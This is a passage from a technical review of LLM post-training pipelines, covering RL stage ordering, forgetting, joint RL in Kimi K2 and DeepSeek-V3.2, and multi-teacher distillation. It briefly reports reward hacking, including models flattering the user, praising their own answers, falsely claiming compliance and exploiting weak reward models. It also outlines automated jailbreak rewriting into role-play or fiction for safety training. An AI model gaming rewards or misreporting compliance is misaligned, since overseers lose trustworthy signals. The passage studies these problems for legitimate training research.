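where *q* is the reward model's score, rescaled within each group of responses in the same way as a GRPO advantage. Suppose the limit is 300 words and two summaries both respect it, with *q* at +1 for the better one and −1 for the worse. They earn 1.73 and 1.27. An elegant summary of 320 words earns nothing. The model can't trade obedience for charm, but it still has a reason to write well.

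The unified model did not need a combined reward. The team ran its instruction-following RL only in non-thinking mode, hypothesizing that a model that has just been through RLHF is less likely to write poor but compliant text when it answers directly. Its IFEval score rose by 40 points to 90.4, while its Arena-Hard score fell by 2.1 points. In thinking mode, which this stage had not trained, it scored 85.3 on IFEval. The 8B model that always thinks was trained with the combined reward, but it lost 3.6 points on Arena-Hard and reached only 83.3 on IFEval.

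Wang and colleagues also tried training instruction following before RLHF and report much worse results, again without numbers. This is plausible because IFEval scores dropped so much during RLHF, and no later stage would have repaired that drop if it had come at the end of the sequence.

### Four arguments that later RL won't erase alignment

Putting RLHF first makes sense only if the later stages leave its effects in place. When a neural network learns one task after another, it often loses the earlier one, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. Wang and colleagues give four reasons why their sequence should resist it:

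1. In RL, the model trains on responses it has just written. Old behavior that still earns reward keeps appearing in the training data, whereas in SFT the earlier examples disappear unless the developer adds them again.
2. RL increases the expected reward and doesn't force the model to reproduce particular text, so knowledge that still helps to earn reward tends to survive.
3. The rewards largely agree, because less rambling and fewer invented facts are improvements in every domain. Forgetting remains possible if two rewards conflict sharply, especially on similar prompts.
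4. The team kept the prompts for different stages as distinct as possible and moved from general domains to specialized ones, so that general habits would not overwrite specialized skills.

The last point only partly supports putting RLHF first. It explains why RLHF shouldn't damage mathematical ability that the model learns later, but not why mathematics RL shouldn't damage alignment, which this order also requires.

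The three stages of RL on mathematics and code that followed instruction-following RL had no detectable effect on Arena-Hard scores. The unified model went from 88.0 to 87.9, the 14B model went from 90.2 to 89.5, and the third model lost half a point. These changes are all smaller than the sampling error, which is about 1.5 points with 500 prompts. IFEval scores also ended within a point of where they had started. If reasoning RL generally made assistants worse at conversation, a measurable decline should have appeared here.

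The evidence has gaps, though. Arena-Hard's prompts are mostly technical, so better reasoning could have hidden a decline in tone or tact. The benchmarks reported after each stage include no safety test, so the scores don't show whether the models still refused dangerous requests. The reasoning RL was also fairly short, at about 650 steps for the unified model and 400 for the 14B model, and a longer run would have been more likely to undo earlier training.

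RLHF's effect on IFEval is harder to reconcile with the first two arguments. The model was also training on its own responses during RLHF, yet it lost much of its ability to follow strict instructions. Sampling from the current model protects a behavior only if the current reward measures it. Mathematics RL probably differs because of its prompts. A request for an essay resembles an IFEval prompt, so a habit changed by RLHF carries over, while a geometry problem looks little like either. The agreement between rewards and the separation of prompts therefore fit the table best.

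### What other experiments say about forgetting

Research on forgetting supports the emphasis on a model's own responses. Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, compared SFT and RL on Llama and Qwen models and found that RL forgot less while learning the new task at least as well. They attributed the difference to training on the model's own outputs, not to the penalty for drifting from a reference model. This matters here because Nemotron-Cascade had no such penalty. *RL's Razor* (2025) reaches the same conclusion about the cause. But *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (2026) reports that SFT forgets far less than earlier work had suggested, so the difference between the two methods may be smaller than it first appeared. It calls for closer study of how training settings affect retention.

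These studies test whether models forget less during RL than during SFT, but a developer choosing the order of RL stages needs to know how much of what a model learns in one stage it forgets in the next. Cai, Liang and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Advancing General-Purpose Reasoning Models with Modular Gradient Surgery* by training Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on chat and mathematics in both orders, with two passes through each dataset. The chat score averages three judged benchmarks, one of which can go as low as −100.

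| Training | Qwen, mathematics | Qwen, chat | Llama, mathematics | Llama, chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat only | 54.8 | 47.9 | 5.0 | 29.2 |
| Chat, then mathematics | 60.4 | 41.0 | 36.0 | −0.1 |
| Mathematics, then chat | 60.0 | 38.3 | 32.1 | 31.0 |

For Qwen, the order made little difference, though training on chat first was slightly better on both measures. Mathematics RL still lowered Qwen's chat performance by seven points. For Llama, mathematics RL erased all the gains from chat training, so alignment had to come last.

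Cai and colleagues explain Qwen's result through entropy, a measure of how evenly a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. Mathematics training lowers entropy and chat training raises it. A model trained on chat first therefore still varies its attempts when mathematics training begins, whereas a model trained on mathematics first varies its attempts too little to learn much from chat. NVIDIA also argues for putting RLHF first, but on the grounds that it shortens the model's reasoning.

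The Llama result doesn't refute Nemotron-Cascade, because the models started from different points. NVIDIA's models had already learned from 2.8 million general examples during SFT, whereas Cai and colleagues' models learned conversation only through a short RL stage with an 8B reward model. NVIDIA's alignment may have lasted as much because of that SFT as because of any property of RL. Cai and colleagues' experiments also reproduce the conflict between instruction following and chat quality. When they added instruction-following RL after chat and mathematics, Qwen's chat score fell from 41.0 to 31.5.

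Later RL can also damage reasoning skills. *Local Conflict, Targeted Repair* (2026) describes a sequence of RL stages in which each stage improved its own domain, but the later ones selectively harmed mathematics. This happened even though the updates for different domains, compared across the whole model, were almost unrelated rather than opposed. The equivalent loss in Nemotron-Cascade was small. Over the stages after mathematics RL, the unified model's AIME 2025 score dropped by 1.8 points and the 14B model's didn't change.

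### What Nemotron-Cascade 2 changed

NVIDIA's next model in the series, from March 2026, has 30 billion parameters and the same base model as Nemotron 3 Nano. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* drops the idea of a single correct order. It argues that the best order depends on the model's behavior, which better SFT data and a wider range of RL tasks had changed.

| Stage | Nemotron-Cascade | Nemotron-Cascade 2 |
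|---|---|---|
| 1 | RLHF | Instruction following |
| 2 | Instruction following | Science questions, tool calls and structured output |
| 3 | Mathematics | On-policy distillation |
| 4 | Code | RLHF |
| 5 | Software engineering | Long documents |
| 6 | | Code |
| 7 | | Software engineering |

The team now runs instruction-following RL before RLHF, although this order gave much worse results in the first project. It reasoned that instruction-following RL can hurt alignment with human preferences, while its new RLHF hardly affects instruction following. It could therefore improve instruction following as much as possible, then use RLHF to recover alignment with human preferences. This order also let the team drop the preference model from the instruction-following reward, so that stage needed less compute.

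The scores are consistent with the second half of that reasoning. The model scored 83.1 on IFBench after instruction-following RL and 82.9 after RLHF and the later stages. However, IFBench is a less sensitive test of this conflict than IFEval. In the first project, IFBench scores rose slightly during RLHF while IFEval scores fell sharply, though the IFBench scores were only about 20–25 and had little room to fall. There are no Arena-Hard scores from before and after instruction-following RL, so the first project still provides the best measurements of the conflict.

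RLHF now lasted about 30 steps instead of 800 and included a penalty for drifting from the starting model. It also used a generative reward model like Nemotron 3 Nano's instead of the 72B one. Any of these changes could explain why the model kept its ability to follow instructions, but the team didn't test them separately.

The team also reversed its advice to run RLHF in both thinking and non-thinking modes. Training in both modes still converged better and slightly improved benchmark scores, but it damaged instruction following so much that later training could not fully restore it. Nemotron-Cascade 2 therefore used only thinking mode for RLHF. The earlier comparison could not have revealed this problem because it didn't include the instruction-following benchmark IFEval.

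### How much distillation recovered

The largest addition is a stage of on-policy distillation halfway through the sequence, in which the model learns from earlier versions of itself. NVIDIA used three checkpoints as teachers, choosing the strongest available for each kind of skill. One was trained with instruction-following and multi-domain RL, another was trained with RLHF directly after SFT, and the mathematics teacher was the SFT checkpoint, before any RL.

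That last choice means the RL stages up to that point had left the model slightly worse at mathematics than when they began. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* explains that some RL with checkable rewards makes a model's output less varied and its reasoning shorter, which can hurt performance on hard problems. In an experiment with mathematics prompts alone, distillation raised the AIME 2025 score from 89.9% to 92.0% within 30 steps, bringing the model back to its teacher's level. GRPO reached 91.0% in 25 steps. The forgetting was modest, since the 2.1 points that distillation recovered amount to less than one problem out of 30.

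The gains in conversation were far larger. On the newer version of Arena-Hard, 52 steps of distillation raised the score from 71.5 to 85.5 for hard prompts and from 40.6 to 71.0 for creative writing. RLHF from the same checkpoint took 160 steps to reach 80.7 and 71.2. Most of the gain from distillation was probably new learning rather than recovery, because the teacher had been through RLHF and the student had not. Without an Arena-Hard score for the SFT model, we can't tell how many of those points the student had lost during instruction-following RL.

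### Whether the claim about forgetting still holds

*Nemotron-Cascade 2* repeats the first paper's claim that RL in separate domains is remarkably resistant to catastrophic forgetting. But it also says that a well-chosen order "does not fully eliminate capability drift" as the number of training environments grows, and it reports noticeable fluctuations between stages. In practice, this revises the claim, since the pipeline includes a repair stage in the middle that would be of little use if the stages rarely harmed one another.

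The narrower claim, that RL on mathematics and code leaves alignment intact, has held up better than the broader one. RLHF still comes before code and software-engineering RL in the new order, and the finished model scored 88.2 on hard prompts and 78.7 on creative writing, both higher than after distillation. Those last stages therefore can't have undone much of RLHF's effect. The broader claim was already doubtful in the first project, where RLHF and instruction following had damaged each other.

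Other developers have drawn different conclusions about order. *When Domains Interact* (2026) found that training on mathematics before science consistently beat the reverse, so order matters even among reasoning tasks. *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026) describes three stages of reasoning RL, followed by a final stage for chat, style and instruction following. The model's developers wanted to gain as much ability as possible from checkable rewards before introducing preferences. Controlling verbosity was NVIDIA's main reason for putting RLHF first, but ZAYA1-8B's developers did this during reasoning RL by giving a bonus for shorter correct answers.

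## Alignment inside the main RL run in Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3.2

In 2025, Moonshot AI and DeepSeek each trained a model on all kinds of tasks in one RL stage, so they didn't have to decide which stage came last. Moonshot's *Kimi K2* (2025) describes a single RL stage covering mathematics, code, instruction following, safety and creative writing. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes one that combined reasoning, agent tasks and human preferences, whereas DeepSeek's R1 had begun with reasoning alone.

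### What K2 took from Kimi k1.5

Moonshot based K2's RL on that of Kimi k1.5, its reasoning model from January 2025. For each prompt, the model writes *K* responses, and training minimises

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\left(r_i - \bar{r} - \tau \log \frac{\pi(y_i)}{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(y_i)}\right)^2$$

Here *r*ᵢ is the reward for response *y*ᵢ, *r̄* is the group's average reward, and π_old is the model that wrote the responses. Each term is zero when the log of the probability ratio equals (*r*ᵢ − *r̄*)/τ, so this value is the target for that response. If τ is 0.5, a response that scores 0.5 above average should become about 2.7 times as likely, and one that scores 0.05 above average about 10% more likely.

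R1's version of GRPO also divided by the group's standard deviation, which is why the best of the four wedding toasts in the earlier example had an advantage of 1.63 although it scored only 0.2 above the group's average. Without the division, its advantage is 0.2, while a correct answer to a mathematics problem that half the attempts solve gets 0.5, so a judge's slight preference no longer outweighs the difference between right and wrong. DeepSeek dropped the division for V3.2 too. This makes the two kinds of reward safer to combine, though neither report gives that as a reason.

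### Rewards for different tasks

K2's run used several kinds of reward:

| Task | Source of the reward |
|---|---|
| Mathematics, science and logic | Comparison with a known answer |
| Code and software engineering | Tests that run the code |
| Instruction following | A program for countable requirements, a language model for the rest |
| Faithfulness to sources | A judge model that looks for unsupported factual sentences |
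| Safety | A judge model that decides whether an attack succeeded |
| Creative writing and open questions | K2's own comparisons of its responses |

For instruction following, Moonshot added a check for false claims of compliance, such as a note at the end of a 400-word essay giving its length as 300 words. For safety, people wrote prompts about topics such as violence and fraud. An attack model then repeatedly rewrote them as role-play, fiction or academic discussion to find versions that got past K2. K2 was thus trained to resist jailbreaks in the same run as mathematics, whereas R1's safety rewards came only in its last 400 steps.

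### K2 as its own judge

For tasks without a checkable answer, K2 both writes the responses and judges them. Moonshot trained it to judge during SFT, using public and in-house preference data. During RL, the judging copy, called the critic, compares responses in pairs and ranks them according to written rubrics.

Moonshot's core rubrics call for clear and relevant answers, natural conversation, and an objective tone without flattery. Two stricter rules target reward hacking. One is that "responses must not begin with compliments directed at the user or the question". The other penalizes "any sentence or clause that explains why the response is good". Presumably, both habits had raised the critic's scores without improving the answers. Human annotators also wrote rubrics for particular kinds of instructions. The critic can weigh most rubrics against its own judgment, but Moonshot can make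 some mandatory.

A model that judges itself could learn to reward its own faults. To prevent this, Moonshot keeps training the critic on responses to checkable tasks. Suppose K2 writes two solutions to a geometry problem and the critic ranks the first higher because it looks tidier, but only the second has the right answer. Checking the answers exposes the mistake, and training can correct the critic. Moonshot expects better judgment on such problems to carry over to tasks that no program can check.

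Some of the skill a critic gains from verifiable tasks probably transfers to subjective ones. A critic that gets better at finding gaps in a proof may also get better at finding them in an essay, but practice on geometry is unlikely to help it judge which of two condolence letters is kinder. Moonshot reports no run with a frozen critic, so the size of the benefit from updating the critic is unknown.

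The continual updates to K2's critic address a problem NVIDIA had with Nemotron 3 Ultra, which exploited weaker reward models during chat training. The critic has the same abilities as the model it judges and changes along with it. But it may also share that model's biases, and more training on mathematics wouldn't remove a preference for a certain style of prose.

### A bias toward confident answers

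Moonshot acknowledges that the rubrics may favor confident answers even when a question is ambiguous or subjective. It attributes this to rules that discourage disclaimers and phrases such as "I might be wrong", and to core rubrics that reward a single clear answer when a user asks for a recommendation. The two strict rules that Moonshot published don't mention hedging, so the discouragement may come from how the critic applies them.

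If a user asks whether to accept a job abroad, for example, K2 may get a higher reward for firmly recommending it than for explaining that the choice depends on facts the user hasn't given. Training the critic on checkable problems could strengthen this preference for firm answers, because those problems have one right answer and hedging never makes a solution more correct.

K2 made unsupported claims in only 1.1% of document summaries on one test. The test measures whether the model sticks to a text it has been given, so the result is little evidence of whether K2 admits the limits of its own knowledge. K2's rubrics discourage expressing uncertainty, whereas NVIDIA later trained one of Nemotron 3 Ultra's teachers to express it.

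### Length, forgetting and slow tasks

To keep responses from growing needlessly during RL, Moonshot set a maximum length for each type of task. The training system cut off any response that exceeded the limit and penalized it. Moonshot says this made K2 considerably more efficient, but gives no figures. Unlike NVIDIA's length control for Nemotron 3 Nano, the limit doesn't favor the shorter of two responses within it.

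To reduce forgetting, Moonshot added a second loss to the RL objective, the PTX loss from InstructGPT. It trained K2 to reproduce a set of hand-picked examples while the model also learned from rewards on its own responses. Adding this loss shows that Moonshot didn't expect joint training alone to prevent forgetting. A joint run protects only the skills its prompts exercise, and even a broad collection of prompts leaves out many skills. Moonshot says the extra loss substantially improved performance across a wider range of subjects, but again gives no scores.

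K2's RL run also used a high sampling temperature early on to encourage varied approaches and a lower one later to make answers more consistent.

Joint training is also harder because some tasks take far longer than others. NVIDIA gave Nemotron 3 Super's software-engineering tasks a separate stage so that they wouldn't delay shorter ones. Moonshot instead paused unfinished attempts and resumed them in the next round, a method it had used for k1.5. The drawback is that the beginning of a resumed attempt comes from a slightly older version of the model.

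### How the finished K2 performed

The original K2, from July 2025, was not a long-reasoning model. Moonshot tested it without a separate thinking phase and capped almost all its outputs at 8,192 tokens. The table compares it with DeepSeek-V3-0324, an updated version of V3, and Qwen3-235B in non-thinking mode.

| Benchmark | Kimi K2 | DeepSeek-V3-0324 | Qwen3-235B |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 89.8 | 81.1 | 83.2 |
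| Multi-Challenge | 54.1 | 31.4 | 34.0 |
| Arena-Hard 2.0, hard prompts | 54.5 | 39.9 | 39.9 |
| Arena-Hard 2.0, creative writing | 85.0 | 59.3 | 59.8 |
| AIME 2024 | 69.6 | 59.4 | 40.1 |

K2 did best on every test, with its largest lead in creative writing, where its own critic supplied the reward. On July 17, 2025, it ranked first among open models and fifth overall on Chatbot Arena, based on more than 3,000 user votes. A single RL run can evidently produce a model that is good at mathematics, strict instructions and conversation. But the three models differ in size, pretraining and SFT data, and Moonshot gives no scores from before RL, so K2's lead can't be attributed to joint training.

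K2's safety results were mixed. In Moonshot's tests of iterative jailbreaks, which revise a prompt until it works, K2 passed 58% of cases on criminal subjects, compared with 53% for Qwen3, 26% for R1 and 21% for DeepSeek-V3-0324. On security subjects, K2 passed 44%, the same as R1 and well below Qwen3's 78%. Moonshot used three prompts per language for each combination of risk and attack, so small differences mean little. K2's two results suggest that training against jailbreaks protected it unevenly.

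### K2 Thinking, K2.5 and K3

K2 Thinking, released later in 2025, does reason at length. *DeepSeek-V3.2* lists K2 Thinking's AIME 2025 score as 94.5%, with about 24,000 tokens per answer. The score shows that Moonshot could turn K2 into a strong reasoner, but it doesn't measure whether the model kept what K2 had learned from its conversational training.

*Kimi K2.5* (2026) extends joint RL to images. Moonshot grouped the training by ability, such as knowledge, reasoning or coding, and mixed text and image prompts within each group. A generative reward model scored both kinds of response. Before adopting this design, Moonshot tested the effect of RL on visual tasks alone:

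| Text benchmark | Before visual RL | After visual RL |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 84.7 | 86.4 |
| GPQA Diamond | 84.3 | 86.4 |
| LongBench v2 | 56.7 | 58.9 |

The gain on MMLU-Pro is unlikely to be chance, because the test has about 12,000 questions. The other two tests are much smaller, so their results are less certain. Moonshot took the result as support for training on text and images together, but it also shows that RL in one area doesn't have to hurt performance in another, even one left out of the training. None of the three tests measures conversation, where Nemotron-Cascade's stages had conflicted most.

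By July 2026, Moonshot seems to have moved away from a single RL run. *Kimi K3* (2026) describes a model with 2.8 trillion parameters and highlights RL in its post-training. Third-party research notes, also titled *Kimi K3*, list the stages in order as SFT, RL training of nine expert models, and on-policy distillation from several teachers. The experts differ by subject and effort level, probably with three subjects at three levels, since the launch announcement lists low, high and maximum effort (Kimi, 2026). If the notes are right, K3 learned its final balance of skills from teachers rather than from competing rewards.

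### DeepSeek-V3.2 after its specialists

Before V3.2's mixed RL, DeepSeek trained separate specialists from its new base model in mathematics, programming, logic, general agent tasks, coding agents and search agents. The training also covered writing and general questions. Each specialist went through large-scale RL and then generated training examples for the final model, both with and without thinking. DeepSeek found that a model trained on these examples performed only slightly below the specialists, and that further RL effectively closed the gap.

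V3.2 still depended on RL aimed at one skill at a time, but that RL trained separate specialist models. V3.2 then trained on text from those specialists and did not inherit their weights. R1's restart from its base model likewise carried over only text.

The final model then trained with GRPO for thousands of steps on all the tasks together. Reasoning and agent tasks had a rule-based reward for the result, a length penalty and a reward for staying in one language. A generative reward model scored general tasks, using a separate rubric for each prompt. Some search tasks also used rubrics, to train the model to give answers that were useful as well as accurate.

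Lambert calls R1's last stage mixed RL too, because it combined checkable and preference rewards. The larger difference is that V3.2 trained with preference rewards throughout, while DeepSeek had limited them to 400 steps for R1 after finding that longer training hurt programming. DeepSeek doesn't explain why it no longer needed the limit. Rubrics may have made the reward harder to exploit, and the programming tasks in the same run would have countered any loss of that skill.

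DeepSeek also changed the algorithm to keep such a long run stable. When a response earned a below-average reward and the model had already become much less likely to write it, DeepSeek excluded it from training, because making it even less likely could do more harm than good. DeepSeek generated responses with top-p sampling, which excludes the least likely tokens, and applied the same exclusions when it calculated the update. It found that this helped the model stay in one language. V3.2 also kept the separate reward that R1 had needed for staying in one language.

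### Scoring with a rubric for each prompt

*DeepSeek-V3.2* doesn't publish its rubrics or its scoring formula. Weng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*, describe how such a reward can work. Before training, a language model writes weighted criteria for each prompt, and another writes programs to check any exact requirements. During training, a judge marks each criterion as met, partly met or unmet, worth 1, 0.5 or 0. It also gives the response an overall mark out of ten. The reward is

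$$R = \frac{s_r + s_c + \alpha s_g}{2 + \alpha}$$

where *s*r is the weighted rubric score, *s*c is the share of exact requirements met, *s*g is the overall mark divided by ten, and α sets how much the overall mark counts.

A user might request a wedding invitation of at most 80 words that includes the date. The criteria might be warmth, clear directions and a suitable tone, with weights of 3, 2 and 1. If the judge marks the first as met, the second as partly met and the third as unmet, the rubric score is 4/6, or 0.67. A 95-word invitation that gives the date meets one of the two exact requirements, so it scores 0.5 on those. With an overall mark of 8 and α at 1, the reward is about 0.66.

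Weng and colleagues trained four models this way for about 800 steps each. The scores below are for two of them.

| Model | IFEval | Arena-Hard 2.0 | Creative Writing v3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 83.5 | 28.3 | 80.4 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash after RL | 89.8 | 47.8 | 83.3 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 85.4 | 30.6 | 77.3 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B after RL | 87.5 | 38.5 | 82.6 |

All four models improved on both IFEval and Arena-Hard. In Nemotron-Cascade, RLHF had raised Arena-Hard while cutting IFEval by up to 21 points, so rewarding instruction following and response quality together seems to avoid much of that conflict. The formula is more lenient than Nemotron-Cascade's combined reward, which gave no reward to a response that broke an instruction. The 95-word invitation still receives most of its reward, so a model could sometimes score higher by breaking an instruction to write a more appealing response.

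### Why joint training might prevent forgetting

DeepSeek says that using a single RL stage balances performance across domains and avoids the catastrophic forgetting common in multi-stage training. When a model trains on chat after mathematics, the chat reward doesn't penalize changes that harm mathematics. If mathematics problems stay in the run, those changes lower the reward on them, so training discourages the changes.

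In a simplified example, a model has one adjustable setting, *x*. The model does best at mathematics when *x* = 1 and at chat when *x* = −1, and the loss for each is the squared distance from its best value. Training fully on mathematics and then fully on chat leaves *x* at −1, where the mathematics loss is 4 and the chat loss is 0. Training on both together with equal weight leaves *x* at 0, where each loss is 1. If mathematics has three times the weight of chat, *x* settles at 0.5, where the mathematics loss is 0.25 and the chat loss is 2.25.

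Joint training therefore produces a compromise, and the weight the developer gives each goal determines which one it favors. A real model has billions of parameters and can often satisfy both goals, in which case carefully sequenced training might work equally well. The argument for joint training is strongest where goals really conflict, as Nemotron-Cascade's chat and instruction-following rewards did.

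The compromise also affects training settings. DeepSeek found that different domains need different penalties for drifting from the reference model, and that mathematics can do better with a weak penalty or none. Its report lists 85,000 agent tasks, more than half of them for search, but doesn't give the number of general prompts or the weight of each domain, so readers can't tell how much of the run went to alignment.

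Which tasks an RL run includes matters as much as how much weight each one gets. In a separate experiment, DeepSeek applied RL to code and search tasks alone, and the model didn't improve on three broader tests of tool use. RL on 4,417 synthetic tasks, such as planning a trip within a budget, did improve those scores. A model may therefore never learn something that is left out of a mixed run.

### The missing comparison

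Neither *Kimi K2* nor *DeepSeek-V3.2* compares mixed with sequential training on equal data and compute. The claimed advantage of mixed training rests on the reasoning behind the design and on the scores of finished models. V3.2's final scores provide little evidence about its alignment, because the main results cover knowledge, mathematics, code, search and tool use, but not IFEval, Arena-Hard or safety. *DeepSeek-V3.2* also reports that the experimental V3.2-Exp and its predecessor had similar ratings on Chatbot Arena, but both had the same post-training, so that comparison tests the new model's more efficient architecture and not its mixed RL.

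V3.2-Speciale, a variant that DeepSeek trained only on reasoning data, is the closest thing to a test. The figures in brackets are average output token counts.

| Benchmark | V3.2 | V3.2-Speciale |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 93.1 (16,000) | 96.0 (23,000) |
| HMMT, February 2025 (mathematics) | 92.5 (19,000) | 99.2 (27,000) |
| LiveCodeBench | 83.3 (16,000) | 88.7 (27,000) |
| Codeforces rating | 2,386 (42,000) | 2,701 (77,000) |
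| GPQA Diamond | 82.4 (7,000) | 85.7 (16,000) |

Speciale did better than V3.2 on all five, but mixing alignment into V3.2's RL run probably doesn't account for the whole gap. Speciale also had a weaker length penalty and extra training on mathematical proofs, and it wrote 40% to 130% more. DeepSeek attributes the gap mainly to length, because it limited V3.2's answers to make the model cheaper and faster to use. DeepSeek gives no conversational scores for Speciale, so the comparison doesn't show what V3.2 gained from mixing in alignment.

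V3.2 also remained verbose despite the length penalty. DeepSeek found that the model often checked its work repeatedly in agent tasks, sometimes until it exceeded its 128,000-token context limit.

According to *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026), Wu and colleagues compared mixed RL with two ways of combining separately trained experts: merging their weights and distilling several teachers into one student. Average scores differed by at most 1.4 points, but scores on individual benchmarks differed by up to 8.6. A developer who cares most about one skill, such as refusing dangerous requests, could therefore have good reason to prefer one method even when the averages are almost the same.

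## Distillation as the final step in MiMo-V2-Flash and GLM-5

The multi-teacher distillation that NVIDIA used for Nemotron 3 Ultra first appeared in MiMo-V2-Flash, a 309-billion-parameter model from the Chinese electronics company Xiaomi. The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) describes three stages:

1. **SFT** on millions of examples of conversation, reasoning, coding and agent work, with and without a chain of thought.
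2. **Specialist training**, with separate RL for search, coding, tool use, mathematics, general reasoning and safety.
3. **On-policy distillation**, in which one student learns from all the specialists.

Xiaomi wanted to avoid what it calls the see-saw effect, in which training one skill makes others worse. The design also lets teams train specialists at the same time with different settings, and if one run fails, they have to restart only that specialist. According to Interconnects, other developers adopted the method partly because the work is easy to divide.

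### One token, two sets of probabilities

The method paper gives the objective. Ma, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MOPD*, have the student write a response *y* and then minimize the reverse KL divergence between student and teacher:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\sum_{v} q_t(v)\,\log\frac{q_t(v)}{p_t(v)}$$

Here *n* is the length of the response in tokens, and *v* runs over every token that could come next at position *t*. The student gives that token the probability *q*ₜ(*v*), and the specialist for the prompt's domain gives it *p*ₜ(*v*). Both models see the prompt and what the student has written so far. In practice, the simplest version uses only the token *y*ₜ that the student actually wrote and gives it the advantage

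$$A_t = \log\frac{p_t(y_t)}{q_t(y_t)}$$

This replaces GRPO's single advantage for the whole response.

Suppose a user asks how to kill a frozen process on a computer. The student has written "I" and gives "can't" and "can" a probability of 50% each. Because the request is harmless, the safety teacher gives them 10% and 90%. The advantage is ln(0.1/0.5), or −1.61, if the student writes "can't" and ln(0.9/0.5), or +0.59, if it writes "can", so training makes "can't" less likely and "can" more likely. Once the student's probabilities match the teacher's, both advantages are zero and the teacher has no further effect at this point in the text.

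The teacher can correct only what the student writes, so it will almost never reinforce a good opening to which the student gives a probability of one in a million. Ma and colleagues also limit each advantage to between −5 and +5 so that a word to which the teacher gives a near-zero probability doesn't dominate the update.

Reverse KL mainly penalizes the student for writing things the teacher would be unlikely to write. *PolicyAlign* (2026) argues that this suits safety training, where the aim is to stop forbidden behavior rather than to reproduce every acceptable answer. The model in *Micius-Flash* (2026) learns from four specialists using forward KL instead, which penalizes the student more for giving low probability to what the teacher would be likely to write.

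By default, Xiaomi also adds an outcome reward, such as one for a correct answer:

$$A_t = \log\frac{p_t(y_t)}{q_t(y_t)} + \alpha A_{\text{outcome}}$$

If α is 0.5 and the response has an outcome advantage of +1, the advantage for "can't" rises from −1.61 to −1.11, so training still discourages the word, but less strongly. Without the outcome reward, the student would maximize this objective by copying its teachers exactly. Adding the reward makes MiMo's last stage partly a mixed RL run, in which the teachers help limit how much training on one task hurts performance on another.

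### Which teacher handles conversation and safety

Each prompt has a domain label and is sent to one teacher, so a mathematics problem goes to the mathematics specialist. *MOPD-Router* (2026) finds that most implementations work this way. The rule is awkward for prompts that belong to two domains. For example, if a user asks a coding agent for a script that secretly deletes a company's access logs and the prompt is labeled "code", the safety teacher never scores the response.

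MiMo has a separate specialist for safety. For helpfulness and safety, a language model judges responses against detailed rubrics and reference answers. None of the six specialties is general conversation, and on Arena-Hard, Xiaomi's best teacher was the student itself before distillation. General helpfulness therefore seems to have come mostly from SFT.

A frozen copy of the student can be a useful teacher. The two are identical at first, so every advantage is zero. As training in other domains changes the student, distillation moves its behavior on conversational prompts back toward the copy's. This preserves abilities the student already had but can't add new ones.

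### How closely the student matches

The table compares the student with the best teacher for each benchmark. The IFBench scores come from Ma and colleagues, and the rest come from Xiaomi. BrowseComp tests web research.

| Benchmark | Before distillation | Best teacher | After distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 89.3 | 93.9 | 94.1 |
| HMMT, February 2025 | 76.9 | 82.6 | 84.4 |
| LiveCodeBench | 77.5 | 82.6 | 83.2 |
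| SWE-bench Verified | 67.8 | 74.2 | 73.4 |
| IFBench | 55.4 | 68.9 | 66.7 |
| BrowseComp | 42.5 | 51.7 | 45.4 |
| Arena-Hard, hard prompts | 50.0 | the student itself | 54.1 |
| Arena-Hard, creative writing | 90.1 | the student itself | 86.2 |

The student matched its teachers in mathematics and competitive programming, where its small leads could be due to chance. It closed 88% of the gap to its teacher on SWE-bench Verified and 84% on IFBench, but only about a third on BrowseComp. The BrowseComp teacher was the only one in the table that came from SFT rather than RL, which may have made it less similar to the student. Xiaomi's claim that distillation preserves the strongest teacher's performance in every domain is therefore too broad.

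The preference score rose on hard prompts and fell on creative writing. If Xiaomi used the usual 500 hard prompts and 250 creative ones, each score has a sampling error of about two points, so either change could be due to chance. The fall in creative writing still suggests that if Xiaomi trained the student to stay close to an earlier checkpoint on these prompts, this didn't fully preserve its performance.

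Neither this comparison nor Xiaomi's main results include safety results, so we don't know how safe the specialist was or how much of its behavior the student learned.

### Distillation against the alternatives

Ma and colleagues compared distillation with mixed and sequential RL, a comparison missing from *Kimi K2* and *DeepSeek-V3.2*. They fine-tuned Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, trained specialists in mathematics, instruction following and software engineering from the resulting checkpoint, and then combined the three skills in several ways. The last column shows the average share of each specialist's gain that the combined model achieved.

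| Method | AIME 2026 | IFBench | IFEval | SWE-bench Verified | Share of gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 54.5 | 42.7 | 84.2 | 35.8 | 0% |
| Specialists | 63.7 | 78.4 | 95.5 | 51.2 | 100% |
| Mixed RL | 63.8 | 75.0 | 94.6 | 48.8 | 88% |
| Sequential RL | 61.9 | 77.1 | 95.8 | 47.8 | 78% |
| SFT on specialists' responses | 63.4 | 81.0 | 93.4 | 45.8 | 82% |
| Merging weights (best recipe) | 64.0 | 78.2 | 95.8 | 48.8 | 86% |
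| On-policy distillation | 65.3 | 77.9 | 93.8 | 50.4 | 94% |

Distillation performed best overall and had no weak domain, but its lead was small. On SWE-bench Verified, the distilled model fixed eight more of the 500 bugs than the mixed RL model, a difference within sampling error.

Sequential RL did worst of the RL-based methods. Most of the loss was in mathematics, which the model learned second and which declined during software-engineering RL. The model learned instruction following first and still had 98% of the specialist's gain at the end. This agrees with Nemotron-Cascade, where instruction following also persisted through later reasoning RL. Ma and colleagues tried only one order, so another might have done better.

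The student needed about 25,000 responses to approach its teacher in instruction following and 30,000 in software engineering, whereas mixed RL needed 150,000 to 180,000 in each domain. But each specialist had already trained on a similar number of responses, so distillation reduces the training needed to combine skills without reducing the total for the pipeline.

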